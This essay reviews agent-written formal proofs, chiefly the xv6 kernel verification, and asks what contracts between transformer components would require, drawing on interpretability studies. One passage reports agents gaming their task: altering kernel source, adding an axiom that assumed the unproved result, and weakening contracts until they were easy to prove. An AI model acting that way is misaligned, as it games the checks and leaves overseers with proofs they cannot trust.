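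Devices are verified in the same way. The disk controller reads and writes memory by itself while the cores run, so the model represents it as another thread. An invariant covers the controller's state and the memory it shares with the driver. One proof shows that the controller maintains the invariant and another shows that the driver does, so neither proof has to cover the ways the controller's and driver's steps can interleave.

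For each kernel function, the project keeps the contract, the machine code and the proof in separate files. Each function's proof assumes the contracts of the functions that function calls, and a fourth file supplies those assumptions from the finished proofs. Many agents could therefore work at once, and Rocq can check the proofs in parallel. Any change to the C source shifts addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs everywhere, but most of the repairs are mechanical. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. The longest, at 12.2 hours, added a check to the C code, which changed the specification as well as the addresses.

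Ownership can also turn a global invariant into local ones. A Unix file may have several names, and the kernel stores a count of them with the file, which must equal the number of directory entries anywhere on the disk that refer to it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich divide this condition up with tokens that exist only in the proof. Adding an entry for a file raises the file's count by 1 and gives the directory a token. Deleting the entry requires returning the token. A procedure that is deleting a name therefore holds a token, which proves that the count is at least 1 without examining the rest of the disk.

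Other properties were harder to split up. xv6 groups its disk writes into transactions, and each transaction may write only a limited number of blocks. At first the contracts counted every write toward the limit, which was too strict because writing the same block twice counts only once. The contracts then had to track the set of blocks that the transaction had already written. The procedure that looks up a file by its path stays within the limit only because, whenever another process deletes a directory along the path, that process has already written the block in question. The lookup's contract therefore also had to account for other processes' transactions.

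### Bugs that the proof exposed

The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the text-search program grep. It also uncovered an error in the official formal model of the processor, which could bring back a memory mapping that another core had just removed.

The researchers found one of the kernel bugs only when they tried to combine two finished proofs. User programs and the kernel send characters to the console through separate pieces of code. Each piece checked that the hardware's buffer had room before writing, and each had a proof. The proofs could not be combined because each assumed that its code had exclusive ownership of the buffer. In the real kernel, both pieces could check the buffer when it had room for only one more character, then both write to it and cause an overflow.

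Strengthening a contract exposed another bug. The function iget takes a file's number and returns the kernel's record of the file. The obvious contract guarantees that the record is in use, but another process might have deleted the file and given its number to a new one. The stronger contract requires the caller to prove that nobody can free the file in the meantime. The procedure for looking up paths couldn't meet this precondition because it had a real bug. If a process was working in a deleted directory whose parent had also been deleted, asking for the parent could crash the kernel.

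### What the people still designed

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, totaling about three times as much text as their paper. The median prompt had 13 words, and most asked for a particular proof. In the long ones, the researchers chose an abstraction for the agents to use or rejected one an agent had proposed.

The researchers found the agents poor at inventing abstractions. While verifying the file system, the agents wrote contracts about the exact contents of disk blocks. These contracts grew so long and fragile that the proofs stalled. The researchers then made the agents define an inode (the kernel's record of a file), a directory and a tree of files, after which the agents finished the proofs. The agents also needed help deciding which function owned which shared data, though they were good at proving functions correct once the contracts and invariants were clear.

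In several tasks, an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. The remedy was to stop the agent, discard its work and start again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each.

Agents sometimes changed the problem to make it easier. One agent could not prove the function that allocates a new inode, so it altered the kernel's source code. On another attempt, an agent added an axiom that assumed what it could not prove. An automatic report of the proof's axioms revealed the added axiom, and the actual obstacle was a bug in a different function. Early in the project, when each function's contract and proof shared one file, agents would weaken contracts until they were easy to prove. Moving the contracts into separate files made it clear to the agents that they should not change them.

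### What agents do elsewhere

The developers of F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, report similar results in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*. Agents wrote a verified garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer uses, and a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts internet connections. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. The garbage collector can replace the one in version 4.14.0 of the language OCaml, and the TLS implementation exchanges data with OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation.

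Proving theorems that people have already stated has become much easier. He et al. built a system in which a small language model proposes the next step of a proof, Isabelle carries it out, and automatic tools discard any step that leads to a claim with a counterexample. The system proved up to 77.6% of a benchmark of theorems from seL4, while an earlier system proved less than 10%. The seL4 team had already done the hardest design work for these theorems by choosing the invariants and writing the statements.

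*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a broader task, using 43 software projects translated into Lean, another proof assistant, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The next best, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed eight. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are probably out of date, but the pattern of failures is still informative.

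A project has 63 specifications on average, so the best agent would have completed hardly any project if its failures had fallen at random. The failures must have clustered. Nine of its 16 unfinished projects still had more than ten unproved specifications, which typically depended on the same few missing invariants. The introduction to *Vero* attributes the difficulty to invariants that span several modules, but the detailed analysis found that a specification was not much harder to prove merely because it referred to another module. The highest failure rate, 47.1%, was for specifications requiring that an output account for all the relevant inputs. An agent can't prove these by looking at one call. It has to find an invariant that holds through a whole series of steps, which is difficult whether or not the invariant crosses a module boundary.

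In the projects that agents completed, about three quarters of the proof text was helper theorems, and almost every project used some of these for several specifications. Agents that chose their own code occasionally replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications, which was legitimate because no specification covered speed. In five such cases they proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original code.

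### Checking contracts without proofs

Ding and colleagues gave up proof to reach larger systems. Their tool, FM-Agent, starts at a program's entry points and works down through the functions they call. At each call it uses a language model to infer what the caller expects, and it merges the expectations of all callers into a specification in ordinary English. The model then works through the function's code, inferring what holds after each block, and reports a possible bug if the result doesn't imply the specification. Finally it writes test inputs for the whole program and keeps the report only if one triggers the bug within ten attempts.

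FM-Agent checked a C compiler, a machine-learning framework, an operating system and a database engine, all written by AI agents and totaling 277,000 lines of code. It took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, and found 522 bugs that the developers had missed. On the compiler it found 339 bugs, whereas a simplified version found 57. The simplified version both derived specifications from the code and skipped the step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

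The confirmed bugs come with a test that anyone can run. A function with no reported bug may still be wrong, because the language model can make mistakes in the specification or the reasoning. FM-Agent handles only sequential code. It examines each function alone, as Hoare logic does, but its results don't form a proof about the whole program.

### Where a verified system can still fail

Klein and colleagues list the ways security proofs fail. The logic may be wrong, the assumptions may be unrealistic, or the property may not mean what people thought it did. A proof assistant almost eliminates the first problem but can't check for the other two.

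The xv6 project came close to an error in the property itself. Its theorem about power failures was vacuous because it assumed that the computer started every time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so nothing that happened before a failure could affect what came after it. The project's notes for agents recorded this, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read that far, and learned of the problem only when they asked an agent whether all the subprojects were complete. Ye and colleagues expected errors like this in their benchmark, so they let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

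A specification can also omit something. In xv6, when a program asked the kernel to kill process 0, the kernel marked an unused slot in its process table as killed. The next process to get that slot died at once. This broke none of the kernel's safety invariants, and the researchers noticed it only because they had to write down what the kill call does.

Assumptions about hardware are the other weak point. To check theirs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with their model. They found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but in one the model's disk handled requests strictly in order while the emulated disk could reorder them, so a correct proof based on the original model would not have applied to the machine. They corrected the model and repaired the proof. The error could also be in the kernel,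 as when xv6 omitted a setting that the RISC-V specification requires. Nobody had noticed because the emulator its developers used for testing turns the setting on by default.

The seL4 proofs have similar limits. They assume that no device writes directly to memory. They also cover almost nothing about timing, so one program may still learn something about another by measuring how long operations take.

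Some properties don't pass from a specification to the code that satisfies it. The abstract specification of seL4 allowed the scheduler to pick any thread that was ready. That was enough for correctness but not for confidentiality, because a scheduler that chose threads according to another program's secret would also satisfy the specification. The team had to remove such choices by making the specification deterministic. That change and the repairs to the older proofs took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months. Even so, Klein and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

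### Contracts or cheaper labour?

Proofs have grown so quickly in the last year or so because agents have made the labour of writing them cheaper. The seL4 team wrote 200,000 lines of proof in about 20 person-years. At that rate, the 1.27 million lines that agents wrote for xv6 would take more than 120 person-years. This comparison overstates the difference, since agents spell out many steps that people leave to automatic search. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich consider a proof at the level of single instructions impractical to write by hand. Concurrent separation logic was already more than twenty years old when this growth began, so it can't account for the change alone.

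The project used 492 agent sessions and 2,765 runs of subordinate agents. This much cheap labour was useful because each function had a contract, so the agents could work separately. When the contracts or invariants were poor, more labour didn't help, and the agents made no progress until somebody improved the design. The *Vero* results also suggest that finding invariants is harder than proving individual specifications, as it was for the seL4 team.

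After finishing the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to translate all of it from Rocq to Lean. Every contract and invariant already existed by then, and the translation needed far less supervision than the original work. The Lean proof was about half as long as the Rocq proof.

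## What would a contract between parts of a trained network have to say?

The components of a transformer have no written contracts like those of the xv6 functions, so we first have to settle what one would contain. It needs four things:

1. A stated boundary, meaning the place where a part exchanges numbers with the rest of the network, and how many numbers cross it.
2. An assumption about which values arrive there.
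3. A guarantee about the part's output that is strong enough for whatever comes next.
4. A frame condition, so that the guarantee survives changes elsewhere in the network.

In software, the programming language already makes a procedure declare its arguments and results, so the boundary has not needed separate mention until now.

As with procedures, any part that meets the contract could replace any other part that meets it. Even where nobody wrote a contract, a researcher can guess one, replace a component with something else that satisfies the guess, and see whether the network still works. If the network stops working, the guess left out something that later components depend on. If it still works, the guess was good enough for the prompts in the experiment, and possibly only for those.

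### A boundary without an assumption

Transformers have a clear boundary between layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* makes this a formal proposition: in a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel through which components in different layers or at different token positions communicate. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that researchers often use for experiments, the stream has 768 numbers per token. For a text of 100 tokens, everything that the seventh layer receives from the first six is therefore a table of 76,800 numbers. Some newer models have wider boundaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers and four parallel streams of 4,096 numbers each, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*

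The boundary is less helpful for a single attention head or neuron because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, the output of either can influence any later component. For a neuron in the first layer, that is nearly the whole network. Two parts also need to agree on more than the size of the boundary. Bagheri (2026) notes in *Neural Interoperability Protocols* that matching dimensions do not by themselves show that two networks can exchange internal states. Similarly, a stack and a queue have operations of the same types but remove items in different orders.

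A component of a trained network comes with no assumption about its inputs. It multiplies any input by its weights and returns a result, so no input is illegal or raises an exception. The nearest thing to an assumption is that inputs resemble those in training. For a component in the middle of the network, this also means that the earlier layers, which produce its inputs, are unchanged since training.

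Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found such an assumption by accident in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They removed layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each read, from the GPT-2 models, then trained the models a little further on a collection of web pages. The largest model still did well on similar pages. On a broader collection called the Pile, its median loss (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, but its mean loss rose from 2.44 to 130, almost entirely because of a few passages. When Baroni and colleagues left out passages containing tokens, such as control characters, that never occur in the web collection, the mean was 2.40. The altered model worked only on text without certain characters, an assumption nobody had known about beforehand.

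### Descriptions found afterwards

Researchers have descriptions worked out after training and then tested, rather than guarantees. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tried to predict from a neuron's weights which tokens drive it most strongly. For the eight strongest, the prediction was right 58.9% of the time, 37 times better than chance, but further down the list it fell below chance. Such a description helps a person understand the neuron but is of little use as a guarantee, because later components receive the neuron's actual output, including the part the description misses.

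Infer also derives its contracts from finished code, but it does so by proof, so they cover every state that satisfies the precondition. The standard for descriptions of networks is looser. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's own on data from a given distribution. An explanation can be faithful in this sense and still be badly wrong on a rare input.

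### The frame problem in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and three components use it. A writes along the direction (1, 0), C writes along (0, 1), and B, which comes later, reads along (0.8, 0.6). If A writes with strength a and C with strength c, the stream holds (a, c), and B reads

0.8a + 0.6c.

With a = 1 and c = 0, B reads 0.8. If C changes its output to −1, B reads 0.2, although A's output is unchanged. If B is a neuron that becomes active only above 0.5, it is active in the first case and inactive in the second.

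A met its guarantee, "write 1 along (1, 0)", both times. A and C write at right angles to each other, which looks like two procedures writing to different memory cells. They interfere because B's read direction overlaps with both. The frame rule of separation logic excludes this case because a command that uses one cell cannot be affected by the contents of another.

To restore locality, B would have to read at right angles to every writer except A. If B reads along (1, 0), it gets 1 whatever C does. But in a space with d dimensions, at most d writers can each have a private reader, meaning one at right angles to all the other writers. If a writer's direction were a mixture of the others, its private reader would be at right angles to that writer too, and would read nothing. So no writer's direction can be a mixture of the others, which limits the number of writers to d.

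The residual stream of GPT-2 small has room for 768 private channels, but the model has 36,864 neurons that each need one. The twelve attention heads in a single layer, with 64 dimensions each, could fill the stream by themselves.

A network can use far more directions if they only need to be almost at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. If thirty other components write with strength 1 along random directions, B's reading is typically off by about 0.2. If 768 do, the error is about as large as A's signal. Nearly perpendicular directions work as long as few components are active at once, so a guarantee would need to include that condition.

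### How much do the parts of real networks overlap?

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the weights to measure the overlap between what each head writes and what each later head reads. Before training, nearly all pairs overlap about as much as random directions would. In trained GPT-2 small, for one of the three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output, 55% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance and 34% significantly less. In the Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, the extra overlap appeared within the first thousand steps. Pairs that overlap less than chance appeared only after that, and their number grew until the end of training. So training does separate some components, but they still overlap, and B needs to be at right angles to every writer except A.

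Some directions are also heavily used. Of GPT-2 small's 768 directions, Wang chose two that carry information about position and that many heads share. Deleting them removed 92.3% of the model's ability to repeat a random sequence it had just seen, and raised its loss on ordinary text by 1.6. Deleting two random directions removed 0.2% of that ability and raised the loss by 0.1.

These overlaps in the weights matter when the network runs. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) altered one or two neurons in four language models of seven to nine billion parameters and measured how the effects of later neurons and other directions changed. Later parts tended to respond more when their read weights lined up better with the altered neuron's write direction, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

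Oskin found that the positive and negative contributions to a neuron's input mostly cancel. About a dozen earlier components account for 90% of the net input, but many thousands account for 90% of the total when signs are ignored. The input is therefore a small difference between large amounts, so it depends on the rest of the network staying as it is. Changing components that seem irrelevant to the neuron can disrupt this cancellation.

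Oskin also found that a trained model of GPT-2 small's size used only about a quarter of its stream's width, the same quarter in every layer. Two new components could therefore communicate along a random direction that nothing else in the model was set up to read. Engineers could probably add a few private channels to a trained network this way, but its original components would still share the crowded quarter.

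### Can the architecture separate them?

One solution is to give every layer's output its own coordinates instead of adding it to a shared sum. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) analyses a small transformer built this way. If the alphabet has q symbols and predictions depend on the last m symbols, the state grows from q numbers to 8q + 6m in three layers. With q = 10 and m = 3, it grows from 10 numbers to 98. The width roughly doubles with each layer, so twenty layers would multiply it by about a million.

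DeepSeek's four streams are a less demanding form of separation, though the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), presents them as a way to improve performance without making training unstable. Zhao and colleagues found that a typical layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses about two of the four, and that the streams hardly mix in the second half of the network. When they blocked mixing there completely, perplexity, another measure of prediction error, rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% when they blocked it in the first half. But 86 attention and MLP layers share the four streams, so many layers still write to each stream.

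In an ordinary stream, earlier outputs remain in the sum but are "no longer individually addressable", as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* puts it. With attention residuals, which Kimi (2026) uses in its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3, each layer instead reads a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and the network learns how to weight them (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). In the example, B could give A's output nearly all the weight. But the weights always add up to 1 and depend on the outputs themselves, so a change in C's output can still take weight away from A's.

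### Normalisation

Layer normalisation creates interference even between parts at right angles. In its simplest form it divides the stream by its length, up to a constant factor, before each read. Suppose B reads along (1, 0), so that C would have no effect without normalisation. With a = 1 and c = 0, the length is 1 and B reads 1. With c = −1, the length is √2 and B reads 0.71. Every component that writes to the stream affects its length, and therefore what B reads.

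Researchers often ignore this and treat the divisor as fixed. When Baroni and colleagues estimated each head's direct effect on GPT-2 small's output this way, the error averaged 49% of the effect's true size. In their version without normalisation, the error was zero. Removing normalisation raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.1 on the filtered text. This source of interference can therefore be removed with little harm to performance, at least in models of this kind, but the limit of d private directions would remain.

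### Exact, bounded and average guarantees

A guarantee about a component can take three forms. Let f be the component and g the description that is supposed to stand for it:

| Guarantee | Condition | Does it chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | g(x) = f(x) for every x that the assumption allows | Yes, as in Hoare's sequencing rule |
| Bounded error | g(x) is within ε of f(x) for every x in a stated set | Yes, if the next part's set covers everything that may arrive, errors included, and we know how much the next part can magnify an error |
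| Average error | g(x) is within ε of f(x) on average over a stated distribution | Not in general |

Descriptions of two components can each have a small average error and still give wrong results when combined. Suppose the first component always outputs a whole number, and its description is always too high by 0.01. The second component's description is perfect on whole numbers and wrong by 100 on everything else. Measured on the inputs each component receives, the average errors are 0.01 and 0. But if we replace both components with their descriptions, the second one receives, for example, 5.01 instead of 5, and the result is wrong every time. A bounded guarantee would have exposed the problem, because the second description would have had to be accurate for every number within 0.01 of a whole number.

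We could instead measure the second description's error on the first description's outputs. That measurement would be valid only for this pair, so we would have to repeat it whenever we replaced either part. The main advantage of a contract is that it makes this repetition unnecessary.

Gauderis and colleagues allow each component's description a small error, and say that accurate descriptions of the components necessarily recover the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the error is zero. The whole-number example is a counterexample when the error is nonzero and measured only on natural data, which the definition permits.

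Bagheri proposes an exact guarantee for networks that exchange internal states. For each meaning a state can have, the contract specifies a set of valid vectors. The sender must always send a vector from the right set, and the receiver must give the correct answer for every vector in it. Any sender and receiver that meet these conditions work together, even if nobody has tested that pair. The receiver's condition is more demanding because it also covers valid vectors that no existing sender produces.

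For networks inside vehicles and other machines, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends contracts that use probabilities or sets of possible values instead of yes-or-no properties. For example, if a contract guarantees that an obstacle is between 20 and 24 metres away, a braking system can assume it is 20 metres away.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) compared testing on samples with bounding the error over a whole set of inputs. They looked for circuits in small image-recognition networks. A circuit is a subset of components that reproduces the network's output while the others stay fixed. The usual method keeps a circuit if it agrees with the network, within some tolerance, on sampled images. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found this way also agreed on every slightly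 altered version of those images. When the search required a proof at every step, all the circuits did. For handwritten digits, the proved circuits had about 16 neurons on average instead of 13, and finding one took ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

They also tested something close to a frame condition. The images stayed the same, but the components outside the circuit could take any values that slightly altered images might give them. Of the circuits found with the other components set to zero, between 38% and 58% still agreed with the network. For circuits found with those components set to their averages, the range was 33% to 63%. Many of these circuits worked only when the rest of the network was in the state the researchers had chosen for the search.

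## Can a component be replaced by a description of what it does?

The most direct test of a description is to build a substitute from it alone, put the substitute in the component's place, and see whether the network works as before. This is demanding because the substitute has to supply everything later components use, including anything the person or program that wrote the description missed.

### Python programs in place of attention heads

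Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write its descriptions as Python programs. The programs predict only a head's attention weights, not what it writes to the residual stream. Each program takes the text of a sentence and returns a table showing how the head divides its attention at every token. The procedure for one head was:

1. Record the head's weights on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.
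2. Show the language model the strongest 2.5% of these weights and ask for a program that reproduces them.
3. Compare the program's predictions with the real weights, show the language model the best and worst cases, and ask for a revision.
4. Keep whichever version does better on other sentences.

The score measures the overlap between the head's attention weights and the program's. It is the sum of the smaller value in each position divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the first token and 0.3 on the previous token, while the program puts everything on the first, the score is 0.7 / (1 + 0.3), or 54%.

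The library contains 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, and cost about $150. The best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% in Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower averages for the first two models, 61% and 67%, which are probably more reliable because they agree with the improvements reported in the main text.

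Hayes and colleagues then replaced the heads' weights with the programs' weights and ran the models, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average across three models. When they instead gave each head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that mostly attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5 to 10% of the heads. So the choice of program matters, even though their check that the categories were cleanly distinct failed.

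Deleting the same heads is a harder baseline to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads did more damage than replacing them with programs at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads replaced first are largely attention sinks, which put most of their attention on one uninformative token and contribute almost nothing. This would also explain why a wrong program can do more damage than deletion, since it adds irrelevant material to the residual stream where the original head added very little.

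The same doubt applies to the question-answering tests. The models kept their scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks when 30 to 40% of their heads were replaced, which Hayes and colleagues take to mean that the replacements capture the role of those heads almost completely. But GPT-2 did about equally well with the heads deleted until roughly half were gone, and TinyLlama until about a third were. On these benchmarks, a blank description of such a head would therefore do about as well as an accurate one.

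The best program for a head was usually one that the language model had written for another head (95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama). The head's own program was best for only six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. If the best program were drawn at random from those written for the same model, we would expect about one such match in each model, so TinyLlama's result is no better than chance. The programs seem to describe common types of attention, such as attending to the first token, and capture little of what distinguishes one head from another. Many procedures can also satisfy the same contract, but their callers rely only on what the contract states, whereas later layers in a network may rely on the difference between two heads that fit the same program.

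The programs do remove one dependency. A head normally computes its attention weights from the residual stream, so a change in any earlier layer can alter them, whereas a program computes them from the text alone. The head's output still depends on the stream, because the head transforms what it reads from there.

### Inserting any value the description allows

An older test, causal scrubbing, needs no substitute for the component. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022. A hypothesis about a network implies that an experimenter can swap certain internal values for values from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The experimenter makes these swaps and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

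Suppose the hypothesis is that a head's output conveys to later components only whether the current token is a number. The experimenter runs the network on a sentence ending in "12" but replaces the head's output with its output from an unrelated sentence ending in "75". If the hypothesis is right, predictions should be about as good as before. If the output also conveys which number it is, later components receive the wrong number and the predictions get worse.

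The same reasoning explains why Dafny did not assume that Abs(3) returns 3. A verifier covers every value that the contract allows, while causal scrubbing tries some of the values that the component produced on other inputs. A hypothesis that every detail of every value matters will always pass, because it permits no exchanges and so the behaviour cannot change. A good score therefore means little unless we also know how much the hypothesis allowed the experimenter to exchange.

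Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed causal scrubbing because researchers had rarely measured how well their interpretations explained a behaviour (*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues have since worked out a general theory of when an understandable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network (*Causal Abstraction*, 2025).

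### Replacement models and their error terms

Most attempts to replace a large part of a network use transcoders. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input. It has many more units, called features, than the MLP, but only a few are active on any token, and people can often describe what activates each one.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. For an 18-layer model they used ten million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. They replaced every MLP in the model with the transcoders and left the attention layers unchanged. This replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less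 than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

The descriptions look better layer by layer, with an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Errors compound because the transcoders learned from the original network's internal values, but in the replacement model each one receives values that other transcoders have distorted. Guarantees that hold only on average fail to chain for the same reason.

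To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at every layer and token to correct the transcoders' output. If the MLP adds 5.0 along some direction and the transcoders supply 4.6, the error term is 0.4. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values the original network computed on this prompt. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but only because it was built to. Finding the error term requires running the original MLP, so the description has not replaced it. The term is also fixed, so it no longer applies if the prompt changes.

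For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced through features to the input, and the rest came from error terms. Ameisen and colleagues also altered internal values in both the corrected model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably in later layers. So a description that reproduces a run perfectly can still be wrong about the effect of a change, which is what someone editing the network would want to know.

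The headline figure has hardly moved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives agreement on only about half of prompts when transcoders replace all the MLPs without corrections. Narrower tests give a wide range of results:

- In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, on prompts from one family of tasks.
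- *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stayed close to its original accuracy with its late layers replaced, but got worse when the replacement covered all layers and all parts of the image.

How closely a replacement matches a layer's output is a poor guide to how well it preserves the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of each MLP, typically a few dozen per token, and trained one linear map to adjust the result. These sparsified MLPs reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence. The transcoders must have used some of their capacity on details that later layers don't use.

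Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those corresponded to single neurons of the original MLP. Two contracts for one procedure can also differ while both being true of the procedure, but most of the unmatched features seem to reflect the transcoder's starting values more than anything the MLP does.

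Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoided substitutes by taking apart the weights. They wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer language model as a sum of simple pieces, and trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. On average, it needed 205 of about 10,000. When they ran the model with only the needed pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training, so by this measure a small rise in loss represents a large loss of ability.

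A description can be exact if it is allowed to be as long as the component. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) built a specification for a tiny two-layer transformer that classifies sequences of brackets. An earlier handwritten version used 15 neurons, but the one derived from the trained weights keeps all 256 in each layer. McCann acknowledges that this version passes several of the tests by construction.

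### Does a description hold in every context?

All these tests measure a description on some collection of text, but a contract must also hold for callers its writer did not anticipate. There is good evidence that a component's role can change with the task. Ameisen and colleagues chose features over attention heads and whole MLPs because these larger components play many unrelated roles on different text.

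A component can also keep the same role across tasks, somewhat like a library procedure with several callers. In 2023 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick reported that a GPT-2 model used most of the same attention heads to work out who receives an object in a sentence and to name the colour of an object in a list. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that state a task as an instruction with prompts that give examples of it. Of the heads that represent the task, 73% were the same for both kinds of prompt, and they produced the same outputs.

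Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard nevertheless observed in 2025 that paraphrasing the prompts for a task could yield very different circuits. To look for the cause, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each prompt in a task that required choosing a singular or plural verb. The prompts followed several sentence templates, which fell into two groups in GPT-2 small. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, and the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

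How much a circuit changes depends on what changes in the prompt. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate pieces of text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of examples did. When the prompt's field labels were also renamed, the overlap between circuits fell by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.

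Counting shared connections can mislead, because two circuits may carry out the same computation through different connections. Finding a circuit on one kind of prompt and testing it on another is more informative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such tests on prompts that differed in how common their words were. The circuits looked different, but they recovered between 81% and 99% of each other's behaviour. To check that the test could detect a real difference, the experimenters trained small models to solve a task by two separate routes. In these models, the circuits transferred well within a route and poorly between routes.

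Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed more than the vocabulary. They varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models:

| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both do | 43 |
| Only one does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

One of the tasks lists the contents of several boxes and then asks what is in one of them. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item recovered 93% of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Someone who tested the description only on questions about the first item would have thought it nearly complete.

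Averaging over many kinds of prompt doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed the boxes task with addition in equal parts and found a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that recovered 92% of the behaviour on addition and 70% on the boxes. It did about as well as the circuits found for each task alone, or better. But it contained two mechanisms, which these scores didn't reveal. The addition circuit failed completely on the boxes, and the box circuit recovered only 12% of the behaviour on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of these separate circuits.

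### What a conditional role costs

A component with several roles could have a contract with several clauses. Wu and colleagues describe what this would look like: if the prompt follows template A, use algorithm A, and if it follows template B, use algorithm B. Software contracts do the same. The complete contract for Abs has one clause for negative numbers and one for all others.

Those two clauses cover every integer, and a caller can tell which one applies. Prompt templates are unlimited in number, and Wu and colleagues know of no principled way to tell in advance which ones use the same circuit. Rai and colleagues can group prompts automatically by how strongly each connection contributes to the answer, but they have to run the model on a prompt to find its group. A component in the middle of a network also reads values from the residual stream rather than the template itself, so a usable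 condition would have to describe the values that indicate a given template. Most published descriptions of components' roles refer to the prompt instead.

Each clause also makes the description longer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus the explanation's complexity. With both quantities in bits, a clause that takes 300 bits to write must raise the log probability of the data by at least 300 bits to make up for its length. If the clause doubles the probability that the description gives to the model's behavior on each prompt in a certain format, it gains one bit per prompt. It then makes up for its length after 300 such prompts, while a clause with the same gain on only one unusual prompt would lower the score.

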